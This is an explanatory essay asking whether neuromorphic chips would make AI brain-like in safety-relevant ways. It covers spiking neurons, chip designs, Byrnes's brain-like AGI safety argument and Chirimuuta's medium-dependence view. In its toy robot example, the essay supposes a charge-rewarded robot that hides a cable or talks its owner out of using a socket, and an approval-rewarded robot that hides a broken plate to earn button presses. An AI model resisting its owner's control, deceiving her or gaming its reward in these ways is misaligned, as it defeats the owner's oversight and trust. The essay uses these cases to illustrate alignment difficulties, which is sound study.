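# Would neuromorphic hardware make AI brain-like in ways that matter for safety?

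## Neuromorphic hardware, brain-like AI and the properties that matter for safety

Neuromorphic hardware consists of computer chips whose circuits imitate features of nervous tissue. Most of these chips send signals as brief pulses (spikes), compute only when a signal arrives, and keep memory beside the processing circuits. The field began with analogue silicon circuits. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the engineer Carver Mead introduced these circuits in 1986. Neuromorphic chips have remained a small part of the computer industry since then, and nearly all of the AI boom has run on graphics processors (GPUs).

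Companies are interested in such chips mainly because they want to use less electricity. Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new silicon architecture, possibly neuromorphic, modeled on the human brain. Tan's benchmark is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while today's AI racks draw thousands of times more.

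Plans like Tan's also raise the question of whether AI running on chips that work more like brains would itself become more brain-like in ways that matter for safety. It might acquire something like hunger or a wish for company, and its inner workings might become easier or harder to understand. Most of the confusion comes from treating "brain-like" as a single property, when a system can resemble a brain in one respect and in no other.

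### A spiking neuron, step by step

An ordinary artificial neuron, like those in today's language models, takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a connection strength (a weight), adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. It outputs the resulting number and keeps nothing from one input to the next. A spiking neuron has an internal level, V, that carries over between inputs. Engineers call V the membrane potential, after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Input raises V, and V leaks away over time. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron sends out one spike, identical to every other spike, and V drops back.

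The standard version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence*, give its equation as

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, V_rest the level to which V sinks when nothing arrives, and τ a time constant that sets how fast V leaks. Simulators usually advance this equation in small steps. With V_rest at zero and a step one-tenth as long as τ, it reduces to a line of school arithmetic: V(next) = 0.9 V + input.

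Suppose the input is 0.3 at every step, the threshold is 1, and V returns to 0 after a spike. Starting from 0, V rises to 0.3, then 0.57, then 0.813, then 1.03, which is over the threshold, so the unit fires. The cycle then repeats, and the unit fires on every fourth step for as long as the input lasts.

Such a unit turns a steady input into a firing rate, and doesn't fire at all if the input is too weak. At an input of 0.6 it fires on every second step, and at 0.2 on every seventh. At 0.1 it never fires, because the leak increasingly offsets the input as V approaches 1. The timing of the first spike can also encode the input, since a stronger input makes the unit fire sooner. Cheng and colleagues describe both codes. Rate codes tolerate noise well, but the receiver has to average over time, and every extra spike uses energy. Timing codes are faster and need fewer spikes.

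Implementations differ in the details. *Improving Liver Disease Diagnosis with SNNDeep* (2025) resets V to zero, as in the example above, but uses a slower leak, with 0.95 in place of 0.9. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used tutorial, keeps 0.9 and a threshold of 1 but subtracts the threshold from V after a spike instead of resetting V to zero. In the example, this would leave V at 0.03 after the spike, and the unit would still fire on every fourth step.

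A spiking neural network consists of many of these units joined by weighted connections. Because a spike is either present or absent, a unit that receives one adds the connection's weight to its V without multiplying anything. Units that receive no spikes have almost nothing to compute.

Anyone can do this arithmetic on a laptop or on paper, without a special chip. *A Robust, Open-Source Framework for Spiking Neural Networks on Low-End FPGAs* (2025) notes that in practice a leaky integrate-and-fire unit can replace the fixed function in an otherwise ordinary neural network. The unit is also a very rough model of a nerve cell, because it copies the spike and the leak but leaves out nearly everything else. In *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) describe how the branches of a real neuron filter their inputs separately,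 respond to the order in which signals arrive and produce their own local spikes. They cite work in which researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to reproduce the input and output of one cortical cell.

### What the chips do differently

A graphics processor contains thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. The network's weights are stored in separate memory and must be moved to the arithmetic units and back. Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* points out that this movement uses up energy and slows the computation. The arrangement suits conventional deep learning, where nearly every unit has a number to process at every step.

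Graphics processors run spiking networks inefficiently. In these networks, a few units fire at irregular moments while the rest stay quiet, and Cheng and colleagues identify two problems this causes. First, the processor's arithmetic units are designed to work in lockstep, so irregular firing leaves some of them idle while others work. Second, the memory system delivers data in blocks, so fetching the single weight needed for a spike often loads a whole block of unneeded weights.

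Neuromorphic chips differ from conventional ones in timing, memory and communication. Each core works when a spike reaches it and otherwise idles, so the chip doesn't need a single shared clock. Each core also stores the weights it uses. Spikes travel between cores as small addressed packets, and *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (Vogginger, 2025) describes a network that can deliver one packet to many destinations at once.

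Fast memory that fits beside computation costs more than twenty times as much per bit as ordinary computer memory, according to Fellous and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers in August 2025. This has kept neuromorphic accelerators to small recognition tasks, while leading AI models have billions of weights. Moving the weights to cheaper memory brings back the problem of irregular access. Fellous and colleagues therefore accept that updating a network synchronously, layer by layer, may remain the best compromise. They also question whether all-or-nothing spikes still make sense, and suggest packets that carry several bits as one alternative. These proposals show that people who build neuromorphic machines do not treat fidelity to the neuron as an end in itself.

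### Analogue, digital and memory-only designs

Neuromorphic chips vary in how closely they imitate nerve cells. BrainScaleS-2, a 512-neuron chip from Heidelberg University, is the closest to Mead's original idea. It is an analogue chip, so it computes with continuous physical quantities. V in the equation above is an actual voltage in a circuit, and the leak is charge draining away. Manufacturing leaves small differences between the circuits, and these affect the result.

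Intel's Loihi 2 is digital. It stores V as a number in a small local memory and updates it by arithmetic, much as in the worked example. SpiNNaker2, a digital chip from the Technical University of Dresden, is even less like biology. Vogginger describes 152 low-power Arm cores, relatives of the processors in mobile phones, with added circuitry that speeds up both spiking and conventional deep networks. In The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*, Hector Gonzalez, a co-founder of the company that sells the chip, says it does not commit its users to spiking neurons. It is closer to a very parallel general-purpose computer with a brain-inspired system for passing messages between cores.

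IBM's NorthPole chip, from 2023, borrows only one feature from the brain, which is placing memory beside computation, and it runs conventional networks without spikes. A chip from Peking University combines memory and computation more closely. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that it stores data and computes in a single memory array, and that its makers want to use it to model brain structures in real time.

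According to Cheng and colleagues, the field moved over the decades from imitating the flow of ions in analogue circuits towards digital and mixed designs, because engineers cared more about the efficiency of sparse, event-driven communication than about strict imitation. The word "neuromorphic" on a data sheet is therefore weak evidence of how closely a chip resembles a brain.

Neuromorphic machines have become large. Intel built Hala Point from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, and the machine went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, the connections between neurons, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Science News compares its neuron count to an owl's.

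Hala Point is no longer the largest neuromorphic computer. According to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025), the university switched on a machine with 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips and more than five million cores in April 2025. Vogginger puts its capacity at up to 5 billion neurons in real time. Four months later, Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips and, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), more than 2 billion neurons. The headline of Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* is hard to reconcile with Dresden's figure. Such counts are rough anyway, because a programmable chip can hold more neurons when each one is simpler.

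The newest large installation, JUBIS, is at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* that it has 656,640 cores. At 152 cores per chip, that is 4,320 SpiNNaker2 chips, about an eighth as many as in the Dresden machine. The supplier, formerly SpiNNcloud, has dropped the reference to the brain from its name and is now called Sparxity. It sells "sparse computing" and is expanding from neuromorphic work into running AI models for customers. Its main selling point is still energy savings.

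### Two meanings of one word

"Neuromorphic" can also describe AI whose design copies the brain, whatever hardware it runs on. The Science News article mixes the two meanings in presenting four neuromorphic approaches to better AI. Two concern chips: the lifelike circuits of BrainScaleS-2, and the effort at Intel and IBM to build such hardware at scale. The other two are software. Ramin Hasani, Daniela Rus and their colleagues at MIT derived "liquid" neural networks from equations for the nerve cells of a small worm. The company Numenta is working on an architecture modeled on the columns of the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and tests its ideas on regular digital computers.

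Patel and colleagues distinguish between hardware (neuromorphic chips), software (computational models based on brain function) and "wetware" (living neural tissue). Other writers group these ideas together. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey that grew out of a university course in computational neuroscience, treat brain science, neuromorphic chips and artificial general intelligence as parts of one converging programme. Live Science reports that the team behind Darwin Monkey likewise hopes its machine will be both a stepping stone to general intelligence and a tool for neuroscientists.

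Much of the AI safety literature uses "neuromorphic" to describe an AI system's design rather than the chip it runs on. Safety writers who worry about "neuromorphic AI" usually mean a system whose builders adopted the brain's methods of learning and motivation, perhaps before they understood them well. Such a system might run in an ordinary data centre. A Loihi 2 chip that picks out changes in a video stream is neuromorphic hardware, but it gives those writers no special cause for concern. From here on, "neuromorphic hardware" means the chips, and "brain-like AI" means AI whose learning and decision algorithms resemble the brain's at a high level, whatever chip runs them.

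A system can have both neuromorphic hardware and brain-like wiring. Fellous and colleagues mention a recent Loihi 2 emulation of the fly connectome, the map of the connections in a fly's brain. Each core has little memory, so engineers had to link many of them to fit the irregular wiring. But someone has to supply the wiring diagram, because the chip doesn't include one.

### Four levels at which a system can resemble a brain

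When someone calls a system brain-like, it helps to ask at what level it resembles the brain. Four levels matter for safety: the material, the signalling, the learning algorithm, and the reward function or drives.

Likeness in material means using the stuff of brains, or something close to it. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports that the National University of Singapore, the data-centre company DayOne and the Australian firm Cortical Labs have switched on a rack of 20 computing units that contain living nerve cells. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives the total as 16 million human neurons, about 800,000 per unit. Silicon chips, including neuromorphic ones, are not like the brain in material, although an analogue chip such as BrainScaleS-2 comes closer than a digital one because physical processes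 in its circuits stand in for physical processes in the cell.

Neuromorphic hardware mostly operates at the level of signalling, using spikes, sparse activity, and events instead of a shared clock. The term "substrate", common in this debate, means the physical thing an algorithm runs on, including both the material and the circuitry.

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system changes with experience. In much of the best recent work, spiking networks resemble the brain in their signals but not in how they learn. Early spiking networks learned by local rules that biologists had observed, in which a connection strengthens or weakens according to the relative timing of spikes on either side of it. Cheng and colleagues report that these rules were hard to scale to deep networks, and that the field revived when engineers found a way to train spiking networks by gradient descent,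 the method behind conventional deep learning. They call this a compromise, in which the field accepts non-biological training for the sake of brain-like efficiency in use.

The last level is what the system learns to pursue. A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a system and so shapes its goals. In animals, much of the scoring comes from drives, which are built-in sources of motivation such as hunger or the wish for company. Learned goals grow out of these drives. The desire for a good reference from a former employer, for example, develops from wanting food, safety and the regard of others. An AI running on ordinary hardware can loosely resemble the brain at this level. Fellous and colleagues note the resemblance between reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, and the brain's reward circuits with their dopamine signals. They also suggest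 that mechanisms for sensing pain and pleasure could serve as a basis for artificial emotions, which they want to use to guide algorithms that are currently purely cognitive.

A system can resemble a brain at one level without resembling it at another. The Singapore rack contains neurons, but Patel and colleagues, two of whom work at Cortical Labs, acknowledge that engineered cultures do not fully reproduce the brain's organisation into modules and hierarchies. Cultured neurons also lack a body and an upbringing. Conversely, a program with artificial hunger and curiosity running on graphics processors would resemble an animal in its drives but not in its physical structure. Most of the disagreement is about the harder question of whether likeness at one level makes likeness at another more probable.

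### What is at stake for safety

Alignment means making an AI system reliably try to do what its designers or users intend. People have suggested that neuromorphic hardware might change three properties of a system that affect how hard this is.

The first property to consider is the system's drives, because its learned goals start from them. Social drives like those of humans might make an AI easier to live with, while a drive for status might make it harder. If drives came with the chip, changing suppliers would be a safety decision. The learning algorithm is distinct from the learned model, which it produces from experience, so engineers may understand the algorithm completely and still have little idea what goals the system has after years of learning.

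Interpretability is how well people can work out what a system represents and why it acts as it does. Spikes might make a network easier to interpret because they are sparse and discrete, or harder because they spread information over time.

Neuromorphic hardware may also affect how well people can test and correct a system. Most current AI models stop changing once training is over ("the model stays frozen", as Rus put it in Science News), so testers examine the same model that people will use. A system that keeps learning in use, as brains do and some neuromorphic chips can, may change after it is tested. On analogue chips, a copy on a second device may also not behave exactly like the original.

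On whether hardware matters to these properties, there are three main views.

- *The algorithm and its reward function settle the matter*: a system's drives and goals come from how it learns and what rewards it, so the same brain-like algorithm would want the same things on a graphics processor as on a neuromorphic chip.
- *Brain-like function needs brain-like material*: what brains do depends so closely on what they consist of that a fundamentally different material could not feasibly reproduce it in full.
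- *Hardware steers which algorithms get built*: a chip puts no motives into a system, but it makes some algorithms cheap and others expensive, and so affects which kinds of AI researchers end up making.

The material view and the algorithm view contradict each other, at least about a full copy of what a brain does. The steering view is compatible with the claim that algorithms determine everything, because it concerns how an algorithm is chosen, not what the algorithm does once it runs. A person can consistently believe that the chip makes no difference to any given AI, while also believing that the chips on sale in ten years will greatly affect which AIs get built.

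## The view that drives come from the algorithm and the reward function, not the chip

*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* develops the algorithm view in detail. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute in California, finished the series of fifteen posts in 2022 and still revises it. Byrnes uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can figure things out and get things done roughly as adult humans can. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety. He isn't promoting brain-like AGI, and he thinks it will probably end very badly unless people solve some problems first.

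### Brain-like by algorithm alone

In the opening post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (last revised in June 2026), Byrnes imagines programmers writing AI code with the same algorithmic ingredients that give people their general intelligence. The code would be able to do the intelligent things people do, for the same underlying reasons. The programmers may have copied those ingredients from neuroscience or reinvented them independently. The code doesn't have to resemble the brain in small details such as spikes or dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs).

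Byrnes compares this with ordinary software. A programmer can compile the same C program for two processors with different instruction sets. The processors carry out different low-level steps, but a chess program will still play chess on both. In this comparison, the brain's learning algorithm corresponds to the C code, and spikes and dendrites correspond to one processor's instructions.

When a reader asked what counts as "brain-like", Byrnes answered that the biggest single test is whether a system uses actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. Its actor component proposes actions, and its critic component estimates how much reward will follow. By this test, a spiking network that diagnoses liver disease isn't brain-like.

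Most of today's chatbots fall outside the definition too. Byrnes's argument concerns systems that learn mainly by pursuing reward, and he holds that large language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. He also holds that conclusions about one class of algorithm don't carry over to the other, so his argument doesn't predict what goals a language model has, whether it runs on a neuromorphic chip or any other hardware.

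### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) separates the parts of the brain that are useless until they have learned something from the rest. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and puts them at more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume. They are the cortex, the striatum (a large structure beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum at the back of the head. At first, their signals are no more useful for the animal's survival than random noise, but they become useful during its lifetime.

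This differs from the old idea of the blank slate because genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Similarly, a conventional neural network's weights start out random, but engineers design its architecture, which may be very elaborate.

The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth post in the series, describes it as mostly genetically hardwired. It contains specific instructions suited to a particular species, such as getting goosebumps when cold.

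In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes explains how the two parts work together. Both receive sensory signals. The steering part compares them with fixed patterns and with the state of the body, and can sometimes act alone. For example, a mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects something like an approaching bird and makes the mouse run away, with no learning required. In other cases the steering part sends training signals to the learning part. When an animal is undernourished, for example, the steering part produces a feeling of hunger, cuts back on growth and fertility, and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. The learning part then adjusts itself to predict and obtain the reward. Over months and years it builds concepts, habits and plans.

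On this view, the reward function is a calculation in the steering part, and the drives are components of that calculation. The steering part has no access to learned concepts such as debt.

That last restriction explains why the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the brainstem. Since the visual cortex learns from scratch, genes can't specify which of its neurons will come to represent a bird. An inborn fear of birds therefore needs its own crude detector. Programmers of a brain-like AI would face the same difficulty. Its knowledge would be a huge learned structure without labels, so they couldn't simply write a line of code that attaches reward to the concept "cure Alzheimer's disease".

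Byrnes's account has some support from elsewhere in neuroscience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it a remarkable synthesis. The article's author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised cost functions (rules that score errors) to train different areas of the cortex. Because the endorsement comes from someone who had already reached a similar view, it is a modest point in Byrnes's favour.

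### Why human-like learning doesn't bring human motives

The cortices of people and squirrels may run broadly similar learning algorithms, but Byrnes argues that people seek status and squirrels bury nuts because their brainstems reward different things. Similarly, he notes, the same machine learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go depending on the reward and data that programmers give it.

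*Two subsystems* sorts the drives a brain-like AI could have by whether intelligence needs them. Some probably are necessary, at least early in training. Without curiosity, a system may never explore enough to learn much. Curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever, so it may also need a drive to attend to people, language or technology. Other human drives, including hunger, disgust and the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness, seem to be optional. An AI could also have drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

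Byrnes's evidence that social instincts are optional comes from people with unusual ones. High-functioning sociopaths can understand language, science and other people, make elaborate plans, and give correct answers about what is honourable, without being moved by any of it. He also mentions the patient SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. These cases show that general intelligence survives large changes in what a person cares about. They don't show that a mind could do without social drives entirely, and Byrnes himself thinks sociopaths keep some, since they would rather manipulate people than toys.

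Byrnes then predicts that researchers who want impressive results will work out the learning part, add the few drives it needs, and reward the system for whatever they want done. Nobody yet knows how the brain implements sympathy, and researchers can get a capable system running without finding out. A reward for a rising bank balance, by contrast, is easy to write and would work well for a while, until the system became able to borrow money or hack into the bank. Byrnes concludes that "radically nonhuman" motives are the default for an AI that learns as people do, and no step in this argument depends on the type of chip.

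Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Numenta, divides the brain similarly but draws a much more reassuring conclusion. He argues that the neocortex by itself has no goals, like a map lying on a table, and that engineers who copy only the neocortex will not copy greed or self-preservation. Byrnes agrees that the neocortex alone has no goals, but objects that nobody plans to build only that part. A system that does useful work needs something to steer it, and the danger depends on what that is. He notes that if programmers permanently set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, to zero, it would make random moves forever rather than adopt justice or anything else as a goal.

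### One learner, two rewards

A toy example makes the argument easier to check. Suppose a household robot runs on a network of leaky spiking units like the one worked through earlier. The network keeps an estimated value for each thing the robot can do. All the values start at zero, and after each attempt the network moves the relevant value halfway towards the reward that it has just received:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

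The robot can clear the table, which pleases its owner but runs down the battery, or sit on its charging dock, which doesn't please anyone. It tries each action three times.

In the first version, the programmer sets the reward to 1 whenever the owner presses a button marked "thank you", and to 0 otherwise. The value of clearing the table rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, while the value of docking stays at 0. In the second version, the reward is 1 whenever the battery charge goes up. The value of docking rises to 0.875, and the value of clearing the table stays at 0. The two robots have the same neurons, thresholds, starting values and learning rule, and differ only in the line of code that sets the reward.

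The robots' behavior differs more once they can also model the world and plan. Anything that reliably leads to reward then becomes a goal too. The robot rewarded for approval learns what its owner likes, which days she has guests and how to tell when she is in a bad mood. It also learns to charge itself, because it can't clear tables with a flat battery. The robot rewarded for charging learns where the sockets are and who tends to unplug things. It may well learn to clear tables too, if owners keep useful robots plugged in.

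The two robots could behave much the same for weeks, until the owner needs the socket for something else. The first robot earns a press of the button by giving it up. The second loses what it has learned to pursue, so it has a reason to talk her out of using the socket or to hide the other cable. Byrnes draws a similar distinction between an agent that finds ethical behaviour motivating in itself and one that behaves ethically to win allies.

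The approval robot isn't safe either. Its reward depends on a button because the programmer had no way to refer to approval itself. A robot that hides a broken plate may get more button presses than one that admits breaking it. Byrnes thinks nobody currently knows how to write any drive, however benign it sounds, that would definitely keep a powerful system under control.

Swapping the two robots' reward lines would change nearly all of their drives, while moving either robot's network from a neuromorphic chip to a graphics processor would change none of them, provided that the network still computed the same thing.

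### What Byrnes has said about neuromorphic chips

Byrnes wrote in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2 June 2020) that he saw "no sign that neuromorphic hardware will be relevant for AGI." His reason was that, as far as he understood, most researchers in the field were working on low-power sensors.

Byrnes was less categorical in the comments. A reader argued that robots with brain-sized computers would eventually need event-driven chips to be affordable, but accepted that the first AGI would probably run as software on ordinary machines. Byrnes replied that he wouldn't rule out neuromorphic hardware. He put the chance that the first specialised chip able to run a human-level algorithm would use spikes at under 10 percent, but wasn't comfortable going below 1 percent, and said the estimate wasn't based on much. He also suggested that spikes might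 be a poor fit for the algorithms behind human intelligence, and might have evolved because no alternative was available.

He does not seem to have changed his mind since. The June 2026 revision of his opening post still answers the claim that brain-like AGI needs a new platform of spiking neurons and active dendrites. In *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, he says that speeding up the code with suitable hardware would come after the algorithm exists, as part of a final stage that he expects to take a couple of years. He expects existing chips to be plentiful enough by then.

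The reason he gave in 2020 is less convincing now. Machines like Hala Point and the SpiNNaker2 installations are not low-power sensors, and their builders intend them for large networks. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster argue that neuromorphic hardware may become important for deploying AI because graphics processors are running into limits on energy, speed and transistor size. They write that brain-like features "bias hardware towards intelligence at scale".

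But that is a claim about where powerful AI will run. Byrnes could be wrong about the market for chips and right about motives.

### Can anyone lift the algorithm out of the tissue?

The comparison with compiled code is weak in one respect. A compiler starts from source code, which specifies what the program has to do and leaves the rest open. Researchers have no source code for the brain, so they have to infer from studying the brain itself which features belong to the algorithm and which are byproducts of the material.

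Byrnes knows how hard this can be, and the 2020 essay contains some of the best examples against his view. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, and it performed a task that seemed beyond its 37 logic gates. The circuit ran differently on supposedly identical chips, and it appeared to exploit electrical effects that a human designer would have ignored. Similarly, neuroscientists have a full wiring diagram of the thirty or so neurons that drive a crustacean's stomach rhythms, but after decades of work they still can't fully explain how the circuit behaves.

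He answers that engineers need only the useful part of what a circuit does, and that this part must be fairly simple even when the mechanism is not. The crustacean neurons produce a rhythmic oscillation, and he can write an oscillation in one line of Python.

This argument is persuasive for rhythms. For the cortex it is uncertain but reasonable, since a general-purpose learner has to exploit general regularities. Byrnes says he is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. He can imagine an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situations, harmed them in 499 others, and has no simple description of what it computes.

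In Byrnes's theory, those are the regions that supply the drives. His argument is therefore strongest for an AI whose programmers write their own reward function, because they don't need to extract anything from the hypothalamus. It is weaker for an AI that is supposed to have human kindness, because copying kindness might require far more biological detail than copying the ability to learn. Byrnes himself warns that the relevant circuitry could be a frightful mess.

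He also has to assume that the reward function is separate from the hardware. In a conventional program it is, since the reward is code that someone can read and replace. Even on a chip whose circuits use a reward signal to adjust their own connections, somebody normally has to decide what triggers the signal.

The learner may depend partly on the reward function. Byrnes thinks a system may need drives such as curiosity and attention to language to become intelligent at all, and he expects the steering part to help set up the learning part's architecture. A brain-like AI might therefore share a little of our motivation, at least early in its development. He suspects that programmers could later turn off the curiosity drive, because by then the system would have learned that seeking information is useful.

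### The dispute over learning from scratch

The two-part picture is controversial. Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would reject it because they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Researchers who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" and compare the newborn cortex to a network that has already learned a good deal would reject it too. Byrnes also counts the neuroscientist Tony Zador's 2019 critique of pure learning as opposing it, and complains that Zador treats the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ.

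He gives several arguments. The areas of adult cortex that handle vision, language and planning look broadly similar, which makes sense if the same kind of learner received different data in each area. Some developmental researchers report that the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, face, head or limb movements. And the cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, which he considers far too many for a genome of under a gigabyte to wire one by one. If their fine wiring is random, anything that reads their output has to learn what it means.

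Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from how many facts about the mind he has been able to explain using the assumption, which is hard for anyone else to weigh as evidence.

A commenter with detailed knowledge of brain development challenged him on the evidence. Cells in the visual cortex respond selectively to edges at particular angles, even in animals whose eyelids experimenters had stitched shut to prevent any visual experience. Edges have been around as long as eyes have, so we would expect evolution to have built in some of this selectivity.

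Byrnes asked whether this held in animals without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that cross the retina before the eyes open and might serve as practice data. The commenter replied that blocking the waves damages the cortex about as much as being born without eyes. This supports Byrnes's view but doesn't settle the matter, since inborn wiring might also need activity to stay healthy. Byrnes added that a head start doesn't have to be in the connection strengths. For example, designers of image-recognition networks build in the expectation that useful patterns are local and can appear anywhere in a picture, but start the weights at random.

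By the end, the commenter still doubted that the brain learns from scratch, but conceded that a program that did so could conceivably reach a very similar working state, and that what evolution put into the cortex might not be strictly necessary.

If the critics are right about the brain, a faithful copy of the cortex could carry over some inborn human content, perhaps including tendencies that Byrnes would place in the brainstem. He would then need to qualify his claim that human-like learning comes without human motives. But this would not strengthen the case that drives come from the chip, because the inborn content would lie in a pattern of connections that engineers could load onto a graphics processor or a neuromorphic chip, or leave out.

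## The view that a mind like ours needs material like ours

Byrnes assumes that engineers can copy whatever matters in a brain and run it on something else. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that nobody will manage to do this affordably for a whole human mind. She thinks the hardware would probably have to consist of living cells for an AI to match the brain's mix of robustness, adaptability and low energy use.

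### Possible in principle, impossible to afford

Philosophers call a process medium independent if it could run in any material with enough distinguishable states. A sender of Morse code, for example, can use flashes, beeps or marks on paper, because only the difference between short and long matters. John Haugeland brought the term into the philosophy of computing in 1985. Many philosophers have reasoned that if thinking is a kind of computation, it too must be medium independent, so a silicon mind is possible in principle. They have mostly treated the resources that computation requires as a side issue.

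Chirimuuta wants to make cost the main issue. She points out that mathematicians already separate two questions about an algorithm: whether it will ever finish, and how much time and memory it needs. An algorithm that would take longer than the age of the universe is no use to anyone, even if it would finish eventually. In her terminology, a system's functions are practically medium independent if and only if they meet two conditions:

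1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have observed in the system.

She treats inorganic materials, carbon-based organic materials and living cells as fundamentally different from one another. "Feasibly" means physically possible with the resources that humans can reasonably expect to have, which excludes speculative technology. She considers only the brain's cognitive functions and ignores others, such as maintaining the cell membrane.

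An office computer meets both conditions. Engineers could build a machine that did the same tasks from another class of chemical components, although the work would be unpleasant and the machine somewhat less efficient. She argues that for a brain, meeting one condition means failing the other. An artificial neural network, spiking or not, runs on silicon but reproduces only a few capacities of the brain area it models. A model that included the molecules might reproduce all of them, but it would be infeasible to run.

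So the question is whether some description in between is rich enough without needing too many resources. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists haven't settled this, and she cites work by Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. But she expects such simplifications to fall short of a whole mind because of the resource argument.

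### The resource argument

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection favoured getting a lot of signalling out of little food. Chirimuuta illustrates one way to do this with a forearm. If the arm can only be up or down, it signals one bit. If an onlooker can tell sixteen angles apart, the same arm signals four bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But the signal is then more vulnerable to noise, because a slight tremor can change the message.

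The richer code is also harder to move to a different material. A light switch has only two positions, so it could replace an arm that is only ever up or down, but not one that signals with sixteen angles.

In an earlier essay, *The case against medium independence* (2024), Chirimuuta makes the same point with a flock of sheep whose positions on a hillside carry messages. One method is to confine the sheep to set paths with electric fences. The fences cost money, but anything that can stand on a path could then replace a sheep. The other method is to let the sheep roam while the sender and receiver gradually work out how to read their natural movements. This is cheaper and conveys more, but the messages then depend on the terrain, the weather and how hungry the sheep are. Goats couldn't simply replace the sheep, because they would wander differently.

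A digital computer represents 0 and 1 with two voltage ranges, and designers use materials and power to keep heat and other disturbances from affecting them. Most of the machine's physical properties play no part in the computation. Chirimuuta argues that evolution didn't have the resources for this waste. It worked with living cells, whose functions didn't need to run on any other material, so it would have used as many of the cells' properties as it could. Functions that rely on so many properties of cells won't transfer to a very different material without a drastic increase in the resources they need.

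She claims only that a portable design would have been far more wasteful, not that evolution found the best possible one. But her argument is about what probably evolved, and neuroscientists would still have to determine how much of the brain's thinking actually depends on the details of its cells.

### Signals that are not spikes

Much of the brain's material may matter to how the mind works. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that many activities besides spikes, the all-or-nothing electrical signals of neurons, play crucial roles in the brain. Some chemical messengers diffuse through the tissue instead of crossing a synapse. Astrocytes, star-shaped cells that don't fire spikes, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. ATP, which cells use as fuel, also acts as a signal between them. In Cao's view, evolution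 has entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing, so a replacement part would have to do several jobs.

Spikes usually affect other neurons by releasing a chemical transmitter at synapses. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, whom Chirimuuta cites, argue that most of the brain's signalling consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, and that the brain needs spikes, which use much more, to send precisely timed messages over long distances. If they are right, a spiking chip copies the brain's long-distance signalling but leaves out most of its local signalling.

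A conference abstract, *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), goes further and proposes that certain neurotransmitters are part of what the brain computes with. It notes that nobody has yet shown otherwise, which is true but weak support because few people have tried.

Chemistry is also hard to simulate in full. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. If thinking required a computer to simulate every such interaction, a digital mind would be infeasible. But Cao's doubts concern the whole range of mental states in an animal going about its life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there, and cites artificial networks that reproduce narrow abilities fairly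 well.

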